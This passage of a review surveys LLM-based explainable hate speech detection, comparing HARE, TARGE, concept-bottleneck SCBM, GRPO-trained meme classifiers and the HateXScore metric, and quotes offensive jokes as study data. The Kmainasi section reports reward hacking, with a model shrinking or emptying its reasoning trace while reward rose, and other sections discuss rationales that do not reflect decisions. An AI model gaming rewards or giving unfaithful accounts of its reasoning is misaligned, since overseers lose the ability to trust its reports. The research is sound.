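*HARE* starts from the observation that human-written implied statements improve detection only marginally when models train on them. It suggests that the statements skip too many steps. One SBIC joke asks how dark the author's humour is and answers that it picks cotton. The annotation, "black folks are slaves", doesn't mention the double meaning of "dark" or the historical link between cotton and slavery. HARE uses GPT-3.5 to write out the missing steps, then trains smaller models on the results:

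1. The program gives GPT-3.5 a post, asks whether it is offensive and why, and begins the answer with a phrase that prompts a step-by-step explanation.
2. In one version, Co-HARE, the prompt also contains the human annotations and asks how the post targets the group and leads to the implied statement. The other version, Fr-HARE, leaves them out. Non-hateful posts without annotations get the Fr-HARE prompt in both versions.
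3. GPT-3.5 writes a rationale. A second prompt contains the post and this rationale and asks for the label.
4. If this label matches the human one, the program keeps the rationale for training. If not, the smaller model trains on the human label alone.
5. The program collects several rationales per post (four for SBIC, eight for Latent Hatred) and trains the smaller model to output the label followed by a rationale.

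When given a joke that white people own pets because they can't own people anymore, GPT-3.5 first pointed out a generalisation about white people, then the allusion to slavery, and then the suggestion that pets have replaced slaves. It concluded from these steps that the joke was offensive.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Flan-T5-large, a text-to-text model that *HARE* trained in four ways. The last two columns show how the models trained on SBIC performed on datasets they were not trained on.

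| Trained to output | SBIC | Latent Hatred | HateXplain | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 81.7 | 78.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Label and human annotations | 83.5 | 80.1 | 68.8 | 64.7 |
| Label and Fr-HARE rationale | 85.2 | 80.5 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| Label and Co-HARE rationale | 84.9 | 81.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |

Compared with training on human annotations, training on GPT-3.5's reasoning raised scores by 0.4 to 1.7 points on the datasets used for training and by up to about five points on DynaHate. The smaller models also did better than GPT-3.5, which was 80.1% accurate on SBIC when it answered directly and 73.5% when it reasoned step by step. GPT-3.5's reasoning was useful for training even though it made the model's own labels worse, probably in part because the program discarded rationales that led to the wrong label.

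These gains are not evidence that the rationales are faithful. GPT-3.5 wrote its reasons before the label used for filtering, but the smaller models output the label first, so their accuracy would be the same if they stopped there. Training on rationales may have taught them what posts imply, or the extra, more varied text may only have reduced overfitting. Training another model on rationales shuffled among posts with the same label would help distinguish between these explanations.

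The filter can also miss faulty reasoning because it checks only the label. GPT-3.5's rationale for the pets joke ends by objecting to a stereotype about white people, whereas the human annotators wrote that the joke presents Black people as inferior. Both readings support the label "offensive", so the rationale passes. Co-HARE's prompt includes an implied statement for hateful posts but not for the non-hateful posts that lack one. This practically reveals the label, so GPT-3.5 only has to justify it.

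A detailed rationale is not necessarily accurate. One joke compares women to cigars that are "7 years old" and come from Cuba in a burlap sack. The model trained on Co-HARE rationales generated a rationale describing the sack as a clear reference to a past sex trafficking scandal in the United States, without naming the scandal. *HARE* presents this as knowledge of historical context, but the model may have made it up.

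*HARE* had GPT-4 grade the explanations for 50 hateful posts that every method had labelled correctly. Both HARE versions scored higher than the model trained on human annotations. But the grading criteria included depth and detail, and the paper acknowledges that GPT-4 tends to favour longer text. This put a model trained to write short explanations such as "women are unbearable" at a disadvantage. The test also excluded mislabelled posts, where a persuasive rationale could do the most harm. In a separate error analysis, the paper found that HARE models sometimes labelled posts offensive because they had become more sensitive to potentially harmful terms.

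### Giving the rationale to a classifier

An alternative is to have the LLM write the rationale and pass it to a separate classifier that assigns the label. *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales* (2024) takes this approach in a system called SHIELD. The paper first concludes that ChatGPT struggled to label posts from five datasets with a 1 or a 0. It then proposes using the LLM's understanding of text to extract rationales as features for a hate speech detector.

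*TARGE* (Hashir et al., 2025) divides the work similarly. Mistral-7B, a small open LLM, extracts the rationale, including offensive words and profanities. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, turns the full post into a list of numbers, and RoBERTa does the same for the rationale. A small network then takes the two joined lists and outputs the label.

The program compares Mistral-7B's rationales with human highlights to catch any that the model made up. It requires a word overlap of at least 0.50 and a cosine similarity (a measure of closeness in meaning) of at least 0.70. If a rationale falls short of either, the program prompts Mistral-7B again until one passes. This raised average overlap from 90.5% to 94.9% and cosine similarity from 69.0% to 72.3%. The loop selects for agreement with people, so these gains show that it made the rationales more plausible, as designed.

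TARGE was much more accurate than DistilBERT, scoring 91.3% against 80.6% on the Gab posts from HateXplain and 62.8% against 52.3% on the Twitter posts. But the loop needs human highlights, which Hashir et al. acknowledge may not exist for new posts. Normal posts in HateXplain have no highlights, so if the program also ran the loop on test posts, part of the gain could come simply from whether a post had highlights.

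Even if the whole gain is real, it doesn't show that TARGE's rationale explains its decisions. The classifier also receives the complete post, so its decisions can depend on the rationale for some posts and not for others. This is the main difference from the designs in ERASER where the second network receives only the selected words. Hashir et al. say in their conclusion that they train exclusively on LLM-generated rationales, but that doesn't match the network they describe.

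The researchers report excellent faithfulness scores, with a comprehensiveness of 0.74 and a sufficiency of 0.001, for the words that integrated gradients ranked highest, not for the rationales from Mistral-7B. The scores show that integrated gradients found words that mattered to the classifier. To test a rationale, the researchers could keep the post fixed, swap in the rationale from another post and count how many labels change.

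### Combining a vocabulary with an LLM

*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) takes part of its explanation from a dictionary of derogatory terms. The researchers collected the terms from Wiktionary and kept 3,904 in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each entry describes the term's offensive and harmless meanings and names the identity characteristic it targets. An LLM helped filter the English and French entries and write the descriptions, and two legal experts checked a 10% sample of these and all the Greek entries.

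The system runs each text through two pipelines. The term-based pipeline searches for words from the vocabulary, allowing for grammatical variants. When it finds one, an LLM receives the text and the dictionary description, decides whether the term is derogatory in this context, and explains why. In the term-free pipeline, an LLM decides whether the text attacks people because of their identity. The system flags the text if either pipeline does. If both do, an LLM merges their explanations into one. Only the term-free pipeline could flag "I really can't stand women like you", since none of the words is derogatory in itself.

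Liartis and colleagues tested the system on 1,600 tweets, each with three human annotations. They used either the large commercial LLM Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The table gives F1 scores against the majority label.

| Language and LLM | Term-based | Term-free | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| English, Llama | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
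| French, Claude | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| French, Llama | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Greek, Claude | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Greek, Llama | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The improvement comes from finding more of the hate speech. For Claude in English, recall rose from 0.76 with the term-free pipeline alone to 0.89 with both, while precision fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. The French Llama model gained most, with recall rising from 0.53 to 0.73. We would expect some increase in recall when either of two detectors can flag a text. The precision figures are better evidence for the vocabulary, because they show that it added few false alarms in most languages. Precision was weaker in Greek, at 0.75 for Claude with both.

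These figures measure detection. Annotators rated the English and French explanations highly, but their ratings measure plausibility. When both pipelines flag a text, the LLM writes the merged explanation only after the decision.

The term-based pipeline guarantees one limited kind of faithfulness. It can't flag a text without a match in its vocabulary, so if it alone flagged a text, removing every matching term would remove the basis for the flag. The system could show moderators which pipeline raised the flag and which term it matched, and both details would accurately describe the decision. Moderators still wouldn't know why the LLM judged the term derogatory in that context.

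### Deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model forces the decision through a fixed list of concepts that people can read. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, built one called SCBM that uses adjectives such as "sexist", "mocking" and "respectful". The program asks an LLM separately about each adjective a_j whether it describes text t_i. It doesn't wait for a written answer, but adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of "yes" as the next token:

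v_ij = Σ_{y ∈ yes tokens} p(y | a_j, t_i)

The running example might score 0.9 for "insulting", 0.8 for "sexist" and 0.1 for "respectful" (invented numbers). A learned gate then raises or lowers the influence of each score, and a small network turns the results into class probabilities:

z_i = sigmoid(W v_i) ⊙ v_i

ŷ_i = softmax(MLP(z_i))

W is a matrix of learned weights, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and MLP is a network with one hidden layer. The explanation consists of the adjectives with the highest values in z_i. An optional penalty in training discourages adjectives from being active for several classes at once, which shortens the list a reader has to consider. The penalty lowered macro F1 by about one point on average.

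Using scores from Llama 3.1, SCBM reached an average macro F1 of 0.685 on five datasets, compared with 0.713 for a large version of RoBERTa trained on the full texts, though it did better than RoBERTa on two of them. Only one of the five datasets has a hate speech class. The others cover offensive language, trolling and counter speech (replies that oppose hate).

Unlike HARE or TARGE, this design guarantees that the last step from text to label depends only on the adjective scores. The small network never receives the post, so two posts with identical scores must get the same label. A developer can set "sexist" to zero, rerun the network and see exactly what changes.

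The list of top adjectives is a less reliable explanation than the design as a whole. A value in z_i shows how active an adjective is after the gate, but not how the network then uses it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "sexist" has a value of 0.8 and "mocking" 0.4, and that the network in effect multiplies them by 0.1 and 2 when it scores the hateful class. Their contributions are 0.08 and 0.80, so "sexist" heads the list but has a tenth of the influence of "mocking". The values are also harder to interpret because each adjective's gate depends on the scores of all the others.

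Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues tested how much individual adjectives matter by shuffling one adjective's scores among the test texts. On the two datasets they used, the average change in macro F1 was below 0.004. Shuffling "insulting" in German offensive language data had the largest effect, lowering F1 by 0.037. Most of the adjectives shown to a user are therefore probably not necessary for the decision on their own. This doesn't make the explanations false, since "degrading" and "derogatory" could each make up for the loss of the other. Shuffling groups of near-synonyms together would be a fairer test.

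Interpreting the scores is harder. In one example, a comment responds to a crude remark about women's bodies by insulting someone with a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. SCBM correctly labels the comment hate speech, and its top adjectives include "sexist" and "gender discriminatory". Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues note that these describe the earlier remark, although the prompt asked about the comment. The label may have depended on the "sexist" score, but a moderator would wrongly conclude that the comment itself was sexist.

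The same could happen with identity terms. If the LLM's score for "sexist" rises whenever a text contains "women", SCBM might flag "I love women" and give sexism as the reason. The explanation would accurately report the score that the network used, but not the keyword that produced it. Adjective scores may also carry general information about a text that has little to do with the adjectives' meanings. When the researchers replaced the experts' adjectives with a list generated by GPT-4o, macro F1 fell only from 0.781 to 0.778 on the German data and from 0.739 to 0.720 on YouTube counter speech. Even counting synonyms, the new list covered just 23.8% of the experts' adjectives. The two lists may describe the same qualities in different words, but these results would also be expected if the exact concepts mattered little.

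A second version, SCBMT, adds a transformer's representation of the full text to the adjective scores and so loses the guarantee. Its classifier, like TARGE's, can use information that no adjective expresses, so two posts with identical adjective scores may get different labels. Average macro F1 rises from 0.685 to 0.696, although it falls on three of the five datasets.

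## Reasoning traces trained by reinforcement learning

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before it labels a post, without any examples of good reasoning. They let the model generate several reasoning traces for the same post, check which ones end in the correct label, and make those traces more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024 for mathematics. Two recent studies apply it to hateful memes, where the model receives a picture with text on it.

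### One group of four traces

A training step has four parts:

1. The model generates a group of G outputs for one post, each with a trace and a label. Random sampling makes them differ.
2. A program gives each output a reward r. A typical rule is one point for the correct format (trace and label between the right markers) and one point for the correct label.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the output's advantage.
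4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage is the distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

A_g = (r_g − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose the correct label for "I really can't stand women like you" is "hateful", and the model generates these four outputs (all invented). The last one lacks a marker, so the program can't find its label and gives it no points.

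| Reason in the trace | Label | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post shows contempt for women as a group | hateful | 2 | 0.90 |
| The post contains the word "women" | hateful | 2 | 0.90 |
| The post is part of a personal quarrel | not hateful | 1 | −0.30 |
| The post treats the person addressed as typical of women | hateful, marker missing | 0 | −1.51 |

The first two outputs get the same advantage, although the second output's reason would apply equally to "I love women." The fourth output has a sensible reason but the lowest advantage.

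This reward scores the label and the format, but not whether the trace accurately reports how the model arrived at the label. Training puts some indirect pressure on the reasoning, because traces that lead to wrong labels become rarer, but only if the label depends on the trace. If it doesn't, training reinforces whatever wording came before a correct label. The pressure is also weaker than in mathematics, where an irrelevant trace rarely ends in the right number. With two labels, an irrelevant trace can end in the right one about half the time.

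The algorithm limits how far each step can move the model. It maximises

(1/G) Σ_g min(s_g A_g, clip(s_g, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_g) − β D_KL

where s_g is the output's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. With ε at 0.2, an output with a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. D_KL measures how far the model has moved from a fixed earlier version, and β sets the penalty for that distance.

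### ExPO-HM

Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, found that this basic method did not produce a better classifier. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images and text, on Meta's HatefulMemes benchmark. The model reached a macro F1 of 75.0 when trained to output only a label, and 74.5 when trained with GRPO to write a trace first. F1 also fell on misogynistic memes (from 78.1 to 76.8) and on memes about LGBTQ+ people (from 75.6 to 73.2). Mei and colleagues attribute these results to traces that miss the target or the type of attack, and to a yes/no reward that carries too little information to correct them.

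ExPO-HM changes the training in three ways, loosely modelled on how human annotators learn the job. First, Mei and colleagues turned each dataset's annotation guidelines into a policy manual, a short list of categories with definitions. Contempt, for example, means "expressing strong disgust, hatred, or intense negative emotion". The model receives the manual with each meme and learns to output the right category. This stage doesn't use explanations written by people. When they trained the model on such explanations instead, the final F1 was 79.2 rather than 81.1.

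The second change is the order of the GRPO training. In the first half, the model only answers questions that ask for a category, such as the type of attack or the group attacked. The second half mixes these equally with yes/no questions. A model is less likely to guess the right one of seven attack types than the right yes/no answer, so a correct category is probably better evidence that the trace was relevant. With this order, the average output on yes/no questions grew from 28 to 52 tokens, which is still only a few sentences.

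The third change is a reward for how decisive the label is once the trace is given. The measure is conditional decision entropy:

h = −Σ_d p(d | x, e) log p(d | x, e)

Here x is the meme, e is the trace and d is a possible label. Entropy is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one label. The bonus depends on h and on whether the label is correct:

| | h ≤ a | a < h < b | h ≥ b |
|---|---|---|---|
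| Correct label | w | w(b − h)/(b − a) | 0 |
| Wrong label | −ρw | w(h − a)/(b − a) | w |

The default values are a = 0.1, b = 0.5, w = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25. The paper's formulas apply w twice, but its text gives w as the maximum bonus. With entropy in bits, a label with probability 0.99 gets a bonus of 0.20 if it is correct and a penalty of 0.05 if it is wrong. At 0.95, the bonus is 0.11 for a correct label and 0.09 for a wrong one. At 0.80, a correct label gets no bonus and a wrong one gets 0.20. A wrong label can therefore get a bonus for being uncertain, but a correct one still gets more in total because being correct adds a full point.

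This table shows results on HatefulMemes as the three changes are added one at a time. GPT-4o mini gave the explanation scores, from 0 to 10, by comparing each trace with a human explanation.

| Training | F1, hateful or not | F1, type of attack | Explanation score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 74.5 | 61.2 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| + policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| + categories first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
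| + entropy bonus | 81.1 | 75.6 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

The full method beats both the label-only model and the best earlier system, which scored 80.2. Most of the fall in entropy came from the policy manual, before any reward for lowering entropy was added.

Mei and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign of good reasoning and report a correlation of −0.78 between entropy and explanation scores. Each of the 60 data points is a whole training run, so the correlation mostly shows that better models do well on both measures. It doesn't show that low entropy on a particular meme means the trace for that meme is good.

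Entropy also can't show whether the trace influenced the label, because the model still receives the meme. If the meme alone makes the label certain, entropy will be low after any trace, relevant or not. A better measure of influence is how much uncertainty disappears when the trace is fixed:

influence = H(d | x) − H(d | x, e)

The first term is the uncertainty about the label when traces vary from run to run, and the second is the average uncertainty after a particular trace. In the earlier invented case, the probability of "hateful" is 0.95 after a trace about contempt (80% of runs) and 0.30 after one about a quarrel (20%). The first term is 0.68 bits and the second is 0.41, so the influence is 0.27 bits. If a model instead outputs "hateful" with probability 0.99 after every trace, the influence is zero, but the entropy is only 0.08 bits, low enough to earn the full bonus.

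The bonus was also supposed to leave the model uncertain when it was wrong. On the validation memes, average entropy was 0.019 for correct labels and 0.048 for wrong ones, which Mei and colleagues call a clear separation. But 0.048 is below 0.1, the threshold at which the penalty for overconfidence begins, so on average the model was almost certain even when it was wrong. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.221 to 0.160. For a model that is always certain, this error equals the share of wrong labels, so the improvement may mainly reflect fewer mistakes.

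The evidence on the quality of the traces is modest. All the memes in the explanation test were hateful and GPT-4o mini also received the predicted label, so some of the gain may come from more correct labels. Human raters gave the traces 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 1.6 for plain GRPO, on a scale where 2 means that a moderator could use the text only after major edits. They also judged that the label followed logically from the trace in every case, up from 96%, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

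### Outputs that shrank while the reward rose

*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) trains a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on HatefulMemes and on ArMeme, an Arabic dataset whose four classes include propaganda. The model writes a private trace, then a label, then an explanation for the user. The trace can influence the label, but the explanation cannot because it is written after the label.

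The model first learned from traces that GPT-4.1 had written with the correct labels in front of it, a version of the distillation used in *HARE*. GRPO then used a reward with five parts:

R = 0.35 format + 0.35 label + 0.12 similarity + 0.08 explanation length + 0.10 trace length

Similarity measures the overlap between the model's explanation and a reference explanation. Explanation length favours about 100 words.

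Without the last part, outputs quickly became shorter while the reward kept rising, especially on ArMeme. The model compressed the trace or left it empty and still got a high reward. Kmainasi and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the model's designers did not intend. Starting from GPT-4.1's traces reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

This also casts doubt on the longer traces from earlier in training. If a model can drop much of its trace and get more reward, the dropped text probably contributed little to the labels. A rising reward alone doesn't prove this, because the reward also covers format and explanations. But accuracy on ArMeme was 72.9% without the reward for trace length and 72.6% with it, so keeping the traces longer didn't make more labels correct.

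The reward for trace length is

R_think = 1 if L ≥ 150

R_think = exp(−(L − 150)² / (2 × 50²)) if L < 150

where L is the length of the trace. A trace of length 100 gets 0.61 and an empty one gets 0.01, while anything beyond 150 earns nothing extra. A weight of 0.10 looks too small to matter, but GRPO only compares outputs within a group. When all of them have the right format and label, the minor parts of the reward decide the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the differences. Four outputs with rewards of 1.00, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94 would get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are about as large as the advantages in the first example, where some labels were wrong.

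With the length reward, trace length became stable. Macro F1 rose from 0.577 to 0.597 on ArMeme and from 0.79 to 0.80 on HatefulMemes, but the explanations did not get closer to the reference explanations. Each result comes from a single training run, and the significance tests compare the final model with the model before GRPO, not with GRPO without the length reward. The small gains could therefore be noise. The reward also measures only length, so a trace full of filler gets the same reward as a relevant one of the same length.

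In one of the paper's examples, the model produces a correct label with a poor explanation. The meme is a photo of a child with a visible medical condition, with a caption about the child's parents being cousins. The reference explanation is that it mocks the child's condition and stigmatises disabled people. Before GRPO, the model classified the meme as dark humour and not hateful. Afterwards, it produced the correct label, with an explanation about stereotypes of incest and the child's "distressed expression". This explanation alludes to genetic problems but omits the child's medical condition. Kmainasi and colleagues present this as improved reasoning, but a moderator who read only the explanation might not realise that the target was disability.

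Kmainasi and colleagues also tried GRPO without human labels, replacing the reward for the correct label with one for agreeing with the majority of the 16 outputs in the group. A trace can therefore earn the reward with a wrong label. Macro F1 on ArMeme rose from 0.597 to 0.612, but on HatefulMemes the share of hateful memes that the model found fell from 72.9% to 64.4%. They think the voting amplified an existing bias towards "not hateful", and that the unlabelled memes may have been too different from the test set.

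### Moderation models and written policies

ExPO-HM learns its policy during training, so a platform that changed its rules would probably have to train it again. Other moderation models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models released in 2025, accept the rules as part of the input. The operator supplies a written policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy before it outputs a decision. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien) studied how well reasoning models adapt to custom policies and found that they need relatively few training examples.

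A reasoning trace is easier to check when the model is given a written policy. If the trace cites a rule against contempt for a protected group, a moderator can check that the rule exists and decide whether it applies to "I really can't stand women like you." A rule that applies makes the trace plausible, but doesn't show that the decision depended on the rule. To test that, the operator can delete the rule and run the model again. If the decision stays the same, the rule wasn't necessary for it.

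*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the same name that moderates text, images, video and audio. The model takes its standard for what is harmful from labelled examples instead. It receives a user's prompt and an AI system's response, generates a reasoning trace, and labels the prompt and the response separately as harmful or not. Hate speech is only one part of this task. The traces in its 181,000 training examples came from larger models that had already been given the correct labels. Those models were therefore justifying a known answer, although three rounds of LLM checks filtered out or revised poor traces.

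For GRPO, the researchers kept only examples on which the model's sampled answers were partly right and partly wrong. If every output in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches the model nothing. Their reward is

R = format × (accuracy − length penalty)

The penalty applies only when both labels are correct and the output exceeds a target length. Zhu and colleagues thus discourage long traces, while Kmainasi and colleagues discourage short ones. Zhu's version has an advantage for faithfulness because it mainly encourages the model to drop steps that the label doesn't depend on, since dropping the others would reduce accuracy. However, if the model can label an example correctly without any reasoning, the remaining text may not affect the label either.

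Zhu and colleagues say that the model provides "transparent rationales for its decisions", and that human moderators can't verify why a black-box detector flagged something. Their main results are F1 scores for the labels, which are not evidence about the rationales. On text prompts, the smaller version averages 83.75, just below the 84.33 of Qwen3Guard, a competing text-only model. It does much better than earlier models on images. But on MuTox, a dataset of toxic speech recordings and one of the test sets closest to hate speech, the two versions score only 42.24 and 45.43.

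### Trace length and decision time

Even if the content of a trace is unreliable, its length might be useful. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, tested whether models generate more reasoning for the cases that take people longer to decide. He created 210,000 synthetic posts that looked like screenshots from X. The posts varied in topic, swearing, which slur they contained (if any), the author's apparent race and gender, the reply, and the number of likes.

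Davidson gave 1,854 adults in the US a hate speech policy based on X's and showed each of them 15 pairs of posts. For each pair, they chose the post more likely to break the policy. He then gave the same pairs and policy to three leading models of mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. After he removed extremely fast and slow responses, 29,664 pairs remained.

People took longer on pairs for which the models generated more reasoning tokens. For each model, an increase of one standard deviation in tokens was associated with just over one extra second of human time. For Grok 4, one standard deviation was more than 1,800 tokens, and the increase in human time was 1.24 seconds. The association is clear but small, since the average decision took 15.1 seconds.

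The effect was much larger when Davidson compared types of pairs. If both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 4.47 seconds longer, about 40% of the median time. The models used 1.06 to 1.15 standard deviations more tokens, an increase of about 60% of the median for Gemini, 100% for o3 and 280% for Grok. Choosing between a post with a racist slur and a harmless post takes little comparison, but when both posts contain the same slur, the choice depends on less obvious differences.

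Davidson suggests that platforms could send posts with long traces to human reviewers, while acknowledging that traces don't always reflect how a model decided. These claims are compatible because the suggestion relies only on the length of a trace. At the time of the study, only Gemini made its traces available, so for o3 and Grok the association rests on token counts alone and would be the same even if the hidden text were entirely misleading.

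Trace length can track difficulty because a model tends to generate more text when the first comparison doesn't settle the choice. In its traces for equally offensive posts, Gemini typically wrote that both broke the policy, then discussed cues such as the author's identity, the topic and the number of likes. A long trace therefore suggests that the obvious cue wasn't enough, but it doesn't show which later cue decided the case. For example, a model might generate 900 tokens about topic and likes, then pick a post because its author appears to be Black. The token count could be the same if the topic had decided it.

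A platform that used length to select posts for review would also have to set a separate threshold for each model. On average, o3 used 303 reasoning tokens per pair, Gemini 898 and Grok 1,600. Retraining could change these numbers, since rewards such as those of Kmainasi and Zhu directly affect length. Davidson's participants and models compared two posts, whereas a moderation system usually judges one at a time.

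Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, also reports that reasoning models, like people, take longer on harder problems. But on the same problem, a model uses more tokens when it gets the answer wrong than when it gets it right, which Wang describes as the opposite of the human pattern. If this holds for moderation, a trace that is unusually long for a particular post would be a reason to doubt the label, even if the reasoning looks thorough.

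## Testing written explanations by editing the text or the trace

If a written explanation quotes "can't stand women" as the reason for a hateful label, a researcher can mask those words and see whether the model still outputs "hateful". If the model generated a reasoning trace before the label, the researcher can also leave the post unchanged and edit the trace. Both tests rerun the model, so they give some evidence about the decision. A third test only asks the model whether its reasons are sound, which measures consistency rather than faithfulness.

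### Masking the quoted words

Hu and Lee presented HateXScore at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. The metric gives each explanation four scores between 0 and 1 and averages them.

The conclusion check (HTC) is 1 if the explanation states whether the post is hateful, and 0 if it doesn't. Quotation faithfulness (QF) compares the model's probability of "hateful" for the post T with its probability after a program has masked the quoted words Q:

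QF = |p(T) − p(T with Q masked)| if the verdict is hateful

QF = 1 − |p(T) − p(T with Q masked)| if the verdict is non-hateful

QF is 0 if the explanation quotes nothing or quotes the whole post. For hateful verdicts, it resembles comprehensiveness but ignores the direction of the change, so an explanation also gets credit for quoting words that made the post look less hateful.

Target-group identification (TGI) is 1 if the explanation names a group from a list of protected groups. If the verdict is hateful, the explanation must also connect that group to the hateful content. The default list comes from the United Nations, but a platform can use its own. The consistency check (CC) depends on the other scores:

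CC = 1 if the verdict is hateful, QF ≥ 0.3 and TGI = 1

CC = 1 if the verdict is non-hateful, QF < 0.3 and TGI = 0

CC = 0 otherwise

HateXScore = (HTC + QF + TGI + CC) / 4

The table scores four possible explanations of "I really can't stand women like you." Each states a conclusion and names women as the group. The probabilities are invented, and those in the first two rows are from the earlier deletion example.

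| Quoted words | Verdict | p(hateful) before and after masking | QF | CC | HateXScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "can't stand women" | hateful | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.96 |
| "women" | hateful | 0.90, 0.15 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.94 |
| "like you" | hateful | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.51 |
| "like you" | non-hateful | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.74 |

HateXScore correctly penalises the third explanation, which quotes words that hardly affected the verdict. But it gives the first two nearly the same score, although "women" alone is a poor reason to call a post hateful. The score covers the quoted words and the named group but not the argument that connects them, so an explanation could quote "can't stand women" and call it a threat of violence without losing points.

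The verdict in the last row is a realistic mistake. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that models' explanations describe "like you" as aimed at one individual when the group is women, but as abuse of a group when the group is trans people.

### Results on six datasets

Hu and Lee tested seven LLMs, all released by 2024, on nearly 16,000 posts from six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. These are the results for HateXplain and HateCheck:

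| Model | QF, HateXplain | Accuracy, HateXplain | QF, HateCheck | Accuracy, HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.677 | 0.766 | 0.813 | 0.922 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.640 | 0.635 | 0.751 | 0.927 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.607 | 0.702 | 0.632 | 0.832 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.447 | 0.555 | 0.554 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.365 | 0.571 | 0.334 | 0.851 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.096 | 0.704 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.195 | 0.670 | 0.156 | 0.853 |

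Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the quoted words mattered. Mistral-7B was more accurate than Gemma-9B on both datasets, but masking the words it quoted usually had much less effect. A larger model didn't necessarily do better either, since Gemma-27B had a lower QF than Gemma-9B on both datasets. Hu and Lee suggest that scaling amplifies memorisation rather than depth of reasoning. A simpler possibility is that a larger model can still recognise a post as hateful from the words that remain. If a post contains two slurs and the explanation quotes one, masking that one may change very little, even though the model used both.

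The averages also combine hateful and non-hateful verdicts, for which QF rewards opposite results. In a second experiment, Hu and Lee added two worked examples to the prompt. GPT-4o then had a QF of 0.885, the highest in the paper, on HASOC, a dataset with about equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful posts. But its accuracy was 0.504 and its F1 was 0.057, which imply that it labelled only about 2% of the posts hateful (the F1 must be for the hateful class, since the average over both classes couldn't be this low). Nearly all of its QF therefore came from non-hateful verdicts that stayed the same when the quoted words were removed.

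### A conflict in the formulas

For a non-hateful verdict, QF is high when masking changes nothing, but CC requires QF to be below 0.3. CC also requires that the explanation name no protected group, so an explanation that passes CC loses the point for TGI. It can therefore score at most about 0.57, while one that fails CC can score 0.75, the maximum for a non-hateful verdict.

The published results don't follow this rule. In KOLD, the Korean dataset, half of the 4,000 posts are non-hateful. GPT-4o's explanations averaged 0.997 on TGI and 0.980 on CC. Under the printed rule, an explanation that names a group can pass only if the verdict is hateful, so at least 97.7% of the verdicts would have to be hateful. Accuracy could then be no higher than about 52%, but Hu and Lee report 74.1%. The scoring program must have used a different rule from the one in the paper.

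A corrected consistency check would still leave a problem with QF. Suppose that a model correctly labels HateCheck's sentence "No Muslim deserves to die" non-hateful and quotes "No" as the reason. Masking "No" might raise the probability of "hateful" from 0.10 to 0.90 (invented numbers), which is strong evidence that the word mattered. But QF would be only 0.20, lower than for a quote that had no effect. For non-hateful verdicts, a high QF shows that the quoted words had little effect on the probability of "hateful", not why the model labelled the post non-hateful.

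One of the paper's examples has a related inconsistency. The model labels a post demanding a 75% cut in immigration as non-hateful, contradicting the dataset's label. The discussion gives the explanation a QF of 1 and a TGI of 0, but the table reverses these values. The total is 0.5 either way, so the total alone doesn't show whether the explanation got the quotation or the group wrong.

### Comparison with human judgments

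Three annotators with moderation experience judged whether each of 600 of GPT-4o's explanations quoted words that affected the verdict, and whether it named the right group. Hu and Lee then converted the automatic scores to yes or no and treated the program as a fourth annotator. Agreement on quotations, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.758 among the three people and 0.783 with the program included. Agreement on groups was 0.731 among the three people and 0.746 with the program.

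The agreement is good, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness applies here too. For quotations, the agreement mainly shows that QF matches people's expectations about which words should matter.

The annotators also judged each post themselves. When the model and the dataset disagreed, the annotators sided with the model in 74.8% of cases when its HateXScore was above 0.5, and in 22.7% when the score was 0.5 or lower. Hu and Lee propose using high scores to find posts that the dataset may have labelled wrongly. One candidate is "hate white people", which Latent Hatred labels non-hateful.

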